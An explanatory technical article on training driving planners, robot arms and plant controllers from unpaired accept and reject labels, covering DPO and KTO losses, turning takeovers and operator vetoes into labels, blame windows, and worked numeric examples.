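# Training autonomous systems from accept and reject labels on logged decisions

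## What accept and reject labels on logged decisions can teach a policy

Autonomous systems such as driving planners, robot arms and plant controllers log the situations they meet and what they do in them. People review some of these decisions one at a time and mark each as acceptable or unacceptable. Engineers can then use these labels to train a better version of the system without letting it experiment in the world. The methods come from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn from fixed records of behaviour, and preference learning, which developed largely around language models. Preference learning usually assumes richer feedback, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Logs of physical systems seldom contain such comparisons, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

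*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies production cars that drove themselves under human supervision in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In one case, a sanitation worker enters the car's path, the car leaves too little room, and the driver takes over. For a learning algorithm, the record consists of a state (seven camera views, laser range data and the car's own motion), a decision (a path for the next six seconds) and a label, which is "reject" if we treat the takeover as a judgment of that path. The log also records what the driver did next, but by then the car was closer to the worker, so the log has only one path and one label for the moment of the decision.

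### The learning problem

Written out, the log is a fixed set of triples

$$D=\{(s_i,a_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n},\qquad y_i\in\{\text{accept},\text{reject}\},$$

where $s_i$ is the state, $a_i$ the decision (or action) and $y_i$ the label. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, store their robot-arm data in just this form. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ in each state $s$. The logging policy is whatever produced the logged decisions: an old software version, a human operator, or a mix of the two. The labels are unpaired, meaning that nobody judged $a_i$ against a second decision in $s_i$. The task is to find a new policy whose decisions people would accept more often.

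In supervised learning each example comes with the right answer, whereas a reject label rules out one decision without showing which alternative would have been right. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes such data from search engines and advertising systems as biased and incomplete, because the log over-represents the decisions the logging policy favoured and contains no feedback on decisions it did not make. If the logging policy never tries some actions, there are cases in which the learner stays suboptimal however long the log grows. For example, if a self-driving car never edges past a parked lorry, even a billion labels on its other decisions may not show whether it should have.

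An online reinforcement learner can try an action, see what follows and adjust, while an offline learner has only the fixed dataset. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline learning where exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible, which covers most of the exploration that a system controlling a car or a chemical plant might do. However, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes in its overview of the field that an offline learner cannot test its guesses about actions that nobody took.

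The simplest offline method is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the logged action from the logged state by maximising $\sum_i \log \pi(a_i|s_i)$. It assumes that an expert produced the log. If the log is full of rejects, we can either clone everything, including the mistakes, or clone only the accepted decisions and discard the rejects. Neither option is very satisfying, but cloning is still useful as a first step. Xia and colleagues clone expert demonstrations to get a base policy, then use a frozen copy of it as the first reference policy for measuring how far the new policy moves during later training.

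### From two decisions to a policy

Pairwise feedback has the cleaner mathematics, and the losses for single labels reuse most of it. The usual measure of distance from the reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on actions the reference policy rarely took. If the reference policy splits its choices 50/30/20 over three actions, a new policy that splits them 80/15/5 has a divergence of about 0.20. A new policy that always takes the third action has a divergence of 1.61.

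Next comes a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, supposes that each action has a hidden score $r(s,a)$, its reward, and that only the gap between two scores matters:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s)=\sigma\big(r(s,a_1)-r(s,a_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

With no gap the choice is a coin flip. With a gap of 2, people pick the better action about 88% of the time.

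Training then aims for high reward without straying far. For each state it maximises the KL-regularised objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,r(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Without that price the policy could drift to actions for which the reward estimates are worthless. The best policy under this objective has a known form, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took it as their starting point:

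$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}.$$

That is, take the reference policy, scale each action's probability up or down by its exponentiated reward, and divide by $Z(s)$ so that the probabilities add to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The log-ratio in the first term is the implied reward. The second term is the awkward one. $Z(s)$ sums over every available action, including all those that nobody has tried, and for six-second driving paths there is no practical way to compute it. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of rewards, and two actions in the same state share the same $Z(s)$. Subtract one from the other and it drops out. What remains is the DPO loss, for a preferred action $a^+$ and a dispreferred action $a^-$:

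$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right).$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred action and lowers the probability of the other action. The change is larger the more wrongly the current policy ranks the two. Training uses no separate reward model and no trial and error.

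When the accepted decision comes from state $s$ and the rejected one from a different state $s'$, the same subtraction leaves $\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\log Z(s')$, and the labels do not determine the size of this difference. Running DPO on such a pair assumes that the two $Z$ terms are equal, which means roughly that the reference policy does equally well in both states. That assumption is false if one state is an empty junction and the other is a lane full of roadworks.

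### Why physical systems rarely supply pairs

Pairs are easy to collect for a language model, because it can generate two answers to one prompt and a person can pick the better one. A car can't try two options from the same moment, because by the time it tries the second, the worker and the car will both have moved. Xia and colleagues give this irreversibility as their reason for abandoning pairs in robot manipulation.

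A takeover looks like half of a preference pair, and some researchers supply the other half. *TakeAD* (2025) treats the expert's takeover action as preferred and the policy's own output as dispreferred, generating fresh outputs as training goes on. These pairs can be used with DPO-style losses, but no person has judged the generated outputs. The method assumes that the expert's action is better than whatever the policy now proposes, which becomes a less safe assumption as the policy improves. Ren and colleagues raise another objection for long paths. Their planner recomputes its path ten times a second, so the vehicle follows only the start of any six-second plan, and a pair would compare a path somebody drove with one that nobody did. They use unpaired labels instead.

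There is at least one exception, Waymo's dataset of rare driving situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 0 to 10 that expert raters gave to each of three candidate five-second trajectories for the same recorded moment. These are proper comparisons within a state, although the raters were judging proposed paths and could not see how each would have turned out. They are also scarce. The public release has such scores for 479 of the 4,021 driving segments, with the test labels held back, and no one draws alternative trajectories for the driving that a fleet logs every day.

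### What a pair cancels and a single label keeps

The small invented log below makes the difference concrete. Reviewers have marked 100 decisions in each of two scenes.

| Scene | Decision | Logged | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: left turn across traffic | wait | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| A | creep | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| A | go | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| B: lane blocked by roadworks | stop | 50 | 20 | 30 |
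| B | edge past | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| B | swerve | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The reference policy equals the logged frequencies, so it splits 50/30/20 in both scenes.

Reviewers accepted creeping in scene A 80% of the time and stopping at the roadworks in scene B only 40% of the time. Yet stopping has the highest acceptance rate of any action in scene B, while creeping has the second highest in scene A. The label depends on both how good the action was and how hard the scene was, and a single reject on "stop" isn't enough to separate the two. A reviewer who compared stopping with edging past in scene B would avoid this problem, because the roadworks are the same for both actions.

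Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the reward as $r(s,a)=f(s,a)+b(s)$, where $f$ depends on the action and $b$ is a nuisance term that depends only on the state. Subtracting the rewards of two actions in the same state cancels $b$, but regression on single scores leaves it in. This cancellation discards nothing the policy needs to learn, because, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, adding a state-only term to the reward changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. The term does matter when a loss scores decisions one at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *KTO*, which introduced the best-known loss for unpaired labels, that it changes the value of individual outputs when the point separating gains from losses stays fixed.

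Comparing actions within a state does not always beat learning from single scores. The nuisance term $b(s)$ is a problem when the learner's model cannot represent it, but a model that can fit it may do fine on single scores. In a simulation with 200 states and eight scored actions in each, Lee and colleagues found that with $b$ set to zero, single scores gave the better policy in every run where the log contained contrasting actions. When such contrasts were rare, increasing $b$ made within-state differences give the better policy. On a language-model task, differences clearly did better from 64 scored responses per prompt upwards, and at 512 they cut the shortfall from the best achievable choice by between 9.7% and 24.0%. A car will never have 64 labelled decisions for one moment. It usually has one, so there is no within-state difference to learn from. The learner can instead pool similar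 states, as the table does by grouping a hundred different moments as "scene B", but the result then depends on how similar those states are.

Single labels also show whether an action is acceptable in absolute terms, which pairs do not. A reviewer who prefers edging past to swerving has not called either acceptable, and the table shows that reviewers rejected both most of the time. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, prove that single quality labels are strictly more informative for some problems and pairs are for others. In favourable cases, noise-free labels make the estimation error shrink in proportion to $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the data halves the error. Human labels are noisy, and under the paper's standard noisy model the usual rate returns. The paper also shows that matching good samples with bad ones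 removes an unknown cut-off between the two when all samples share that cut-off. If the effective cut-off in a driving log changes from scene to scene, matching an accept in scene A with a reject in scene B does not remove it.

A loss for single labels has to set a zero point, and that choice affects which policy training favours. Suppose each accept scores 0 and each reject scores 1, and training looks for the policy with the lowest total after reweighting the log towards that policy's choices. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that a policy can then get a perfect score of zero by avoiding every logged decision, including the good ones. If each accept scores −1 and each reject scores 0 instead, the policy lowers its total by choosing accepted decisions. Pairwise losses don't have this problem, because adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

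People also find absolute judgements harder than comparisons. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave online workers seven tasks, asking some to enter numbers and others to pick the larger of two items. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven. For the areas of circles, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 18% of the orderings implied by the numbers. The result carries over only in part to accept and reject labels, which are cruder than numbers, but workers still have to apply the same standard from one item to the next.

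How much a label reflects the difficulty of the scene depends partly on the standard the reviewer applies. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) models people as judging regret, meaning how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best that was possible from where it started. If people do judge that way, their labels don't reflect the difficulty of the starting state, and even stretches from different states can be compared. A reviewer who accepts "stop" at the roadworks because nothing better was available is judging regret, while another might judge the outcome and reject the same stop because the car ended up blocking the lane. The log stores both verdicts in the same column.

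## Turning operating logs into accept and reject labels

Most operating logs don't contain accept and reject labels, so engineers have to derive them from recorded events. A car records that its driver took the wheel, and a plant records that an operator changed a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. Engineers must decide which of the system's decisions each event counts against, and how to label the far larger number of decisions that nobody reacted to. If a driver took the wheel only to leave the motorway and the event was labeled a reject, nothing in the training loss distinguishes it from a reject caused by a bad decision.

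### Reviewing recordings afterwards

The simplest labels come from a person who watches a recording and accepts the system's decision if they think it was good enough, or rejects it otherwise. If a clip has no label, usually nobody reviewed it, so engineers can leave it out of training. The main risk is hindsight. A reviewer who has seen a pedestrian step into the road may reject a path that was sensible two seconds earlier, when the pedestrian was standing still. Stopping the clip at the moment of the decision avoids this, but then the reviewer can't see whether the decision worked.

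Criticising a decision is easier than supplying the right one. Beck, Littman and Papakipos (2019), in *ReNeg and Backseat Driver*, ran into this when they tried to train a steering policy without letting the car explore. A person drove a simulated car for an hour, 20 minutes of it well and 40 minutes deliberately badly, weaving about or drifting to the side of the road and back. Asking a critic for the correct steering angle didn't work, because people judge angles poorly when their own steering has no effect on the car. So the critic turned a wheel to show which way the driver was erring and roughly by how much. With $c$ as that correction, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $\theta$ as the driver's steering angle, the score was

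$$f=\begin{cases}1-|c| & \text{if } c \text{ and } \theta \text{ point the same way, or } |c|\le\varepsilon\\ -|c| & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\varepsilon$ allowed about five degrees of tolerance. Turning left too gently in a left-hand bend still earned a positive score, while turning left when the car should have gone right earned a negative one. The good driving got a score of 1 throughout. Training minimised $f\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$, where $\hat\theta$ is the policy's own angle, which pulls the policy towards well-scored actions and pushes it away from badly scored ones.

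Policies trained this way lasted over 1.5 times as long before crashing or leaving the road as policies that cloned the positive examples alone. Beck and colleagues also tried turning the scores into accept and reject labels by rounding each one to 1 or −1. At the default training settings, this raised the time on the road from 6 seconds to about 30. Keeping the graded scores and raising the learning rate did even better, so the gradations seem to have carried some useful information.

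Beck and colleagues use a small example to show that nothing limits how far the loss pushes a policy away from bad actions. The log holds one action for some state, an angle of −1 with a score of −1. The best angle is +1, and the policy currently predicts −2. The loss drives the policy further left, away from both the bad action and the good one. A critic's wheel would have pointed right in that state, but the score records only how bad the action was, and a plain reject label also omits the direction.

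### What a takeover records

Supervising drivers take over anyway, so collecting takeovers as reject labels takes little extra effort. But a takeover shows only that the driver preferred to drive at that moment, not necessarily that the system's last decision was wrong. Accept labels are usually inferred from the absence of a correction. Xia and colleagues, for instance, give robot actions that nobody corrected the same code as expert demonstrations.

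A driver's takeover may not mark a bad decision by the system. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) studied recordings of 16 men using Cadillac's Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. They grouped 214 Super Cruise takeovers and 525 Autopilot takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In the largest group, with 67% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 62% of the Autopilot ones, the car stayed at highway speed with little change in speed or steering. Takeovers followed by braking were the next most common, and the car reached an exit or minor road within a minute in 42% of these for Super Cruise and 50% for Autopilot. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining groups to unwanted actions by the system, such as hard braking or large steering movements while following a slow car. Those groups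 contain 9% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 15% of the Autopilot ones.

If these figures are typical, marking the last decision before every takeover as a reject would be wrong most of the time. They may not be typical, because the Autopilot recordings date from 2016 to 2018 and nearly all the driving was on highways, where a system that only keeps its lane has to hand over at the exit. A planner that follows a route through a city has more chances to do something wrong. The sorting also uses only the car's motion, and a driver annoyed by the system can still take over calmly. Still, Yang and colleagues, using a scheme from a 2021 study of real-world driving by Gershon and colleagues, conclude that the calm and braking takeovers mostly reflect the trip or the next manoeuvre.

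Drivers give a similar range of reasons for taking over. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta. Anticipated failure was among the most common themes, with 138 mentions. Drivers also took over to try the limits of new software (35 mentions), because a passenger was uncomfortable (28), because they enjoy driving (17), because of the length or timing of the trip (14), and for no reason they could name (8). These counts come from matching keywords in transcripts, so they reflect what drivers talk about more than how often each kind of takeover happens. In the survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76% of respondents reported switching the automation off when they did not trust it, and 68% when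 driving was fun.

Anticipated failures are hard to label because the driver takes over before the system has done anything wrong. The reject is based on the driver's prediction, and nobody will find out whether the car would have braked in time. A cautious driver will produce many such rejects on decisions that were fine. Nordhoff also describes the system switching itself off because the driver was not paying attention or had put the wrong force on the wheel. Unless the log records whether the driver or the system ended the automation, these shutoffs look just like takeovers.

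Decisions are harder to label when the driver didn't intervene, because the driver may have approved, may have disliked the decision too mildly to act, or may have been looking at a phone. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a report from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes 20 volunteers who drove with driver assistance for a month. They took both hands off the wheel and fiddled with electronics more often as they came to trust the system. An accept inferred from a lack of intervention is therefore probably weaker evidence of approval in the fourth week than in the first. Some cars, including those with Super Cruise, have a camera that tracks the driver's gaze, and engineers could use it to keep only the accepts from when the driver was watching the road. Even then, an accept would mean only that the decision wasn't bad enough for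 the driver to intervene.

### Vetoes and automatic rules

Some systems propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. A veto is a cleaner label than a takeover because the operator judged that particular proposal, so it is clear which decision was rejected. But a vetoed action never runs, so the reject is always based on a prediction of what would have happened. In these systems, the meaning of silence depends on the software. If unanswered proposals lapse, silence indicates neither an accept nor a reject. If they go ahead by default, silence looks like an accept, even though the operator may have been away from the desk.

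Operators can also edit a recommendation before accepting it. In Control Global's *AI reduces time-to-value in advanced process control*, an operator can change a recommended limit from 250 to 240 and then press accept. If the log keeps only the button press, it will show an accept for the value the operator had just corrected. Keeping both numbers gives a preference pair, with 240 preferred to 250. The log then contains both pairs and single labels, and converting the edit into a plain reject of 250 would lose the comparison with 240.

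The summary statistics that companies keep cannot replace records of individual events. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) describes a controller that recommends transfers, which operators accept or replace with their own. The paper reports that accepted recommendations made up an average of 23.92% of the daily amount transferred before the new controller was deployed and 73.93% afterwards. The rise may reflect better recommendations, but these are shares of the amount transferred, so one large accepted transfer can outweigh a dozen small rejected ones. The shares also leave out cancelled recommendations.

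Automatic rules can replace the human altogether. In *TakeAD*, a rule-based driver runs alongside the learned policy in a simulator, with access to every object's exact position. It takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. Rules like these don't tire and apply the same criteria every time, whereas a human may take over just because they enjoy driving. However, a difference in steering isn't necessarily a mistake, since there may be two good ways round a parked van. An accept from a rule means only that nothing the rule checks for went wrong. The rule-based driver also sometimes collides, leaves its route or gets stuck, so people inspected the data to remove those cases.

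Industrial rules tend to be lists of limits. MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube* describes a system that checks each action against safety constraints set by the operators, before the local control system checks it again. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial AI advice against a plant's documented constraints, recommends judging the proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. The same separation would help with human labels. An operator may reject "open the bypass valve, because the pump is failing" because the pump is fine, even though opening the valve is the right action. A policy that outputs only valve positions would then learn from that label to avoid a correct action.

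### What to label, and how far back to blame

A label can cover a single action, a segment, or a whole trajectory from the start of a task to its end. Whole-trajectory labels suit tasks with a clear result, such as seating a part with a robot arm, because anyone can record whether the attempt succeeded. However, a reject label then applies to every action in a failed attempt, including the good ones. Labeling single actions avoids this, but nobody can judge ten steering decisions a second, and a tenth of a second of driving seldom looks good or bad in isolation. Segments are more practical here because a reviewer can reasonably judge three seconds of driving as a whole.

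Another problem arises when each decision is a planned path, because logs often record the path the car actually followed instead of the one the system planned. If the driver takes over one second into a six-second path, the recorded path contains one second of the system's driving and five seconds of the driver's correction, as can happen in the logs of Ren and colleagues. A reject label on that path then applies to the driver's correction as well as the system's driving.

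A log records when a takeover happened but not which decision caused it. The usual solution is a blame window, a fixed period before the takeover in which every decision is labeled a reject. Xia and colleagues use the ten steps before a human correction, and Ren and colleagues use six seconds. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second and drives well until 27.5 seconds into a recording, when it fails to slow for a car pulling out. The driver takes over at 30 seconds, so only the last 25 decisions before the takeover are faulty.

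| Blame window | Decisions rejected | Made before the fault | Made after the fault | Faulty decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 2.5 s | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 6 s | 60 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| 30 s (everything before the takeover) | 300 | 275 | 25 | 0 |

The six-second window catches every faulty decision, but more than half of its rejects fall on decisions that were fine. The one-second window rejects only faulty decisions but misses 15 of them. If the engineers leave those 15 unlabelled, they lose some data. If they treat everything outside the window as accepted, the dataset gains 15 wrong accepts at the start of the mistake, when a better decision would have helped most. As a compromise, they can reject the last second and leave the previous five unlabelled. In this case, that yields ten correct rejects and no wrong labels, but it discards 50 decisions.

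A 2.5-second window would fit this takeover exactly but not the next one, because the gap between fault and takeover depends on how fast the driver reacts and how visible the fault is. A driver notices at once when the car brakes for nothing, but may not notice for half a minute that it is in the wrong lane for its exit. The harm from a wrong reject also varies. Following another car at a steady distance will appear thousands of times elsewhere in the log with accept labels, which should outweigh 35 stray rejects, but in a rare scene those 35 may be the only labels.

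Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to find the start of the fault separately for each takeover. They took cases from 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt those cases in a simulator. Their method uses a model of how other road users moved in the policy's past training. For each moment before the takeover, the model generates 1,000 predictions of where a nearby object will be one second later. If the object's real position has a probability below 0.01% under those predictions, the method treats the situation as new to the policy. The first such moment counts as the start of the fault. If there is none, the method classes the takeover as casual and drops it.

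They then retrained the policy in simulations built around the chosen moment, using fewer than 5% of the cases. Starting the simulation at the moment of takeover gave almost no improvement, because the fault had already happened. Moving the start earlier helped only up to a point. With the estimated start, the policy passed 82% of tests in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 81% of those in which a car cut in. With a randomly chosen start, it passed 49% and 50%, and in 39% of the crossing tests the car became too timid and got stuck. This was reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the numbers don't transfer directly to blame windows for labels, but they support the idea that the fault usually comes before the takeover and that blaming the wrong moment can make a policy overcautious.

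The evidence that Zhou and colleagues can recognise casual takeovers is weaker. They sampled 2,400 frames of normal driving, in which no driver had taken over, and treated each as a takeover made for no reason. Their method classed 92.5% of the frames as casual, or 99.7% when it ignored objects more than 20 metres away. The method detects only odd behaviour by other road users, so it would class a takeover after a missed turning on an empty road as casual. Yet navigation problems account for over a third of the takeovers in Ren and colleagues' logs.

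A takeover can also be justified when the planner did nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues placed rubbish in the road that the car's perception system failed to report, and had a simulated driver stop for it. The method correctly found the planner not at fault in 94.7% of these frames. Without such a filter, the reject label would be applied to a state in which the road looked clear to the planner, and training on it would make the planner less likely to proceed on clear roads.

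### Operators in industrial plants

Plant operators have been accepting and refusing advice from software for years, often in what the industry calls advisory mode, where the software recommends settings and a person decides whether to apply them. In a well-known case, Google used such a system in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system, which began recommending ways to save energy in 2016. Managers chose which recommendations to apply, and the cooling systems used around 40% less energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Google then gave the software direct control, partly because applying the advice took "too much operator effort and supervision", according to the company's announcement, quoted in MediaPost.

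A recommendation that nobody applied may therefore have been a good one that arrived when operators were busy. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a similar problem among radiologists, who disengage from AI advice because reconciling it with their own reading takes effort. It suggests that a system losing the attention of experienced users may be advising too often. Engineers collecting reject labels from a control room should probably count only explicit refusals and give operators a way to record that they had no time.

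After a few hundred sensible recommendations, an operator may approve the next one out of habit, without reading it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) has people make their own decision before they see the AI's. It then calculates the acceptance rate only for cases where the two differed, separately for correct and incorrect advice. A plant could check for habitual approval in the same way on a small sample of decisions, by asking for the operator's own setpoint before showing the recommended one. If an operator always switches to the recommended setpoint, whether it is good or bad, their accept labels are not useful.

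*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) evaluates a controller by feeding it the plant's historical states one at a time and comparing its advice with what the operators did. This is a fair way to inspect a controller without risking the plant. But the operators never saw the advice, so a difference between it and their actions is not a reject. Labeling it as one would assume that whatever the operators did was right.

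In slow processes, the decision responsible for an outcome may have been made minutes or hours earlier, rather than seconds. *Shadow operator* (2023), on training operators of air-separation plants, describes a case in which an operator lost control of a reading and handed over to an automatic safety supervisor. Because the process responds slowly, the reading kept rising for some time after the handover before it returned to normal. Anyone who labelled decisions by what the reading did next would have rejected the supervisor's actions and perhaps accepted some of the operator's earlier mistakes. In a real plant, several people may adjust several settings before the effect of the first change appears.

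*Managing the unexpected* (2025) studied operators handling alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant and found that some measures of their behaviour helped predict whether they would respond correctly. A plant that collected such measures could give more weight to an operator's silence when those measures suggested that the operator was following the process.

Heating and cooling systems in buildings produce far more overrides, from people with no training. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for managing energy in groups of buildings, cites a case study in which 7 of 20 occupants raised their thermostats at times that matched no environmental variable in the data. A policy given only temperature and weather data could not learn to avoid those overrides. An override is decent evidence against the old setting, but poor evidence that the person wanted the new one. *Data-driven Identification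 of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) found that after a first manual change, about 52% of users made one more and about 20% made several in a row. Those who made several seem to turn the thermostat further to make the heat come faster.

An industrial process may have only a handful of people qualified to judge it, so one person's standard can shape most of the labels. If the same operator always works nights, that operator's standard also gets mixed up with whatever is different about running the plant at night.

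We found no published plant controller trained on unpaired accept and reject labels, though there may be one, particularly in power grids. The nearest experiment used comparisons. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) describes three operators searching for good settings of temperature, water feed and screw speed on an extruder, a machine that pushes a mix of pea and hemp protein through heated screws to make a meat substitute. An algorithm proposed the settings, the machine took 5 to 10 minutes to produce a sample, and the operator judged whether it was better than the previous sample, worse, or the same. Each operator answered "same" two to four times. After 30 samples, all three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found settings they preferred in up to four further attempts of their own.

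Each sample could be compared with the previous one here because the recipe stayed fixed and the previous sample was still warm. The algorithm also chose each new setting in order to learn from it, so this was not offline learning.

One rule in the experiment indirectly introduced single labels. Operators stopped a run if they expected the proposed settings to block the machine or produce clearly flawed material, and the stopped run counted as not preferred to the previous sample. This is really a reject, because the operator judged the settings unacceptable in themselves and had no finished sample to compare. The model of Erarslan and colleagues still treats it as a comparison and infers that the previous sample was noticeably better. If two runs in a row were stopped, this rule would rank the second below the first, although neither had produced a finished sample to judge.

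## How the Kahneman-Tversky loss works

A loss for single labels needs a level above which a decision counts as a gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues' KTO loss sets that level with a method from prospect theory, which describes how people value gambles. The derivation replaces the parts of the economic formula one at a time and keeps little of the original. KTO is still used, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, builds on it to train models that write code.

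### From gambles to policies

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below a reference point, such as what they had before. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, add two principles. Each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). Their value function depends only on $d=z-z_0$, the difference between an outcome $z$ and the reference point $z_0$:

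$$v=d^{\,\alpha}\ \text{ for a gain } (d\ge 0),\qquad v=-\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha}\ \text{ for a loss } (d<0).$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature and $\lambda$ the loss aversion. In experiments that asked people what sure sum they would take in place of a gamble, the medians were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. With those parameters, winning \$100 has a value of about 58 and losing \$100 a value of about −129. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100. Its expected value is \$60, but the value function rates it about the same as a sure \$30. In the full theory, people also misjudge the probabilities. KTO leaves that part out, on the grounds that people never see all the probabilities a language model assigns.

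To get a training loss, Ethayarajh and colleagues first replace money with the implied reward from DPO, $r(s,a)=\log\big(\pi(a|s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\big)$. It is positive if the new policy makes the logged decision more likely than the reference policy does.

The loss replaces the power function with the logistic curve $\sigma$, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The slope of $(z-z_0)^{0.88}$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches $z_0$, and every example starts training at $z = z_0$ because the two policies are identical and every implied reward is zero. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at that point. Like the original, it bends downwards for gains and upwards for losses. A new constant $\beta$ sets how quickly it flattens.

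The reference point is the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy, which equals the average implied reward of the decisions the new policy would make in that state. An accepted decision therefore counts as a gain only if training has raised its probability by more than this average. DPO instead compares the preferred action with a dispreferred action for the same state, but an unpaired log doesn't provide such pairs.

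Finally, two class weights replace $\lambda$: $\lambda_D$ for accepted examples and $\lambda_U$ for rejected ones. The complete loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,y)\sim D}\big[\lambda_y-v(s,a)\big],\qquad z_0=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

$$v(s,a)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(s,a)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y=\text{accept}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r(s,a))\big) & \text{if } y=\text{reject.}\end{cases}$$

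Here $\lambda_y$ is the class weight for the label, and subtracting $v$ from it only keeps the loss nonnegative. The loss does not use a second action from the same state.

The gradient shows what one label does. Writing $u=\beta(r-z_0)$, each example changes the log-probability of its own decision with a force of

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,(1-\sigma(u)),$$

upwards for an accept and downwards for a reject. The force is greatest at the reference point and fades on both sides. This limits the problem that Beck and colleagues found in their steering loss, which kept pushing the policy away from a bad action however far it had already moved. The cost is that KTO also stops learning from labels that the policy fits very badly, whether those labels are mistakes or just hard cases.

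Training treats $z_0$ as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain its purpose by saying that a policy that bluntly raises the reward of accepted examples also raises the KL divergence, and so makes no progress. That is true of the loss value, but a higher $z_0$ affects the update only by moving examples along the curve. Rejected decisions that the policy already avoids move further into the flat part and have less effect on the update, while accepted decisions above the reference point move back towards the steep part.

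### One step in scene A

Take the left turn across traffic from the invented log, where the reference policy splits 50/30/20 between waiting, creeping and going. Suppose training has moved the policy to 50/40/10, with $\beta=1$ and both class weights at 1. The reference point is

$$z_0=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.5}+0.4\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.3}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}=0.046.$$

| Decision | Reference policy | New policy | Implied reward | Reward minus $z_0$ | Value if accepted | Value if rejected |
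|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.046 | 0.489 | 0.511 |
| creep | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 0.242 | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| go | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.739 | 0.323 | 0.677 |

The value of an accepted "creep" has risen from 0.5 to 0.560, and that of a rejected "go" from 0.5 to 0.677. The value of an accepted "wait" has fallen slightly below 0.5 because the reference point has moved up, even though the probability of "wait" hasn't changed. The average loss over all 100 labels in the scene has fallen from 0.500 to 0.473. Moving the ten points from "go" to "wait" instead of to "creep" would have lowered it slightly more, to 0.467, because reviewers accepted waiting more often than creeping.

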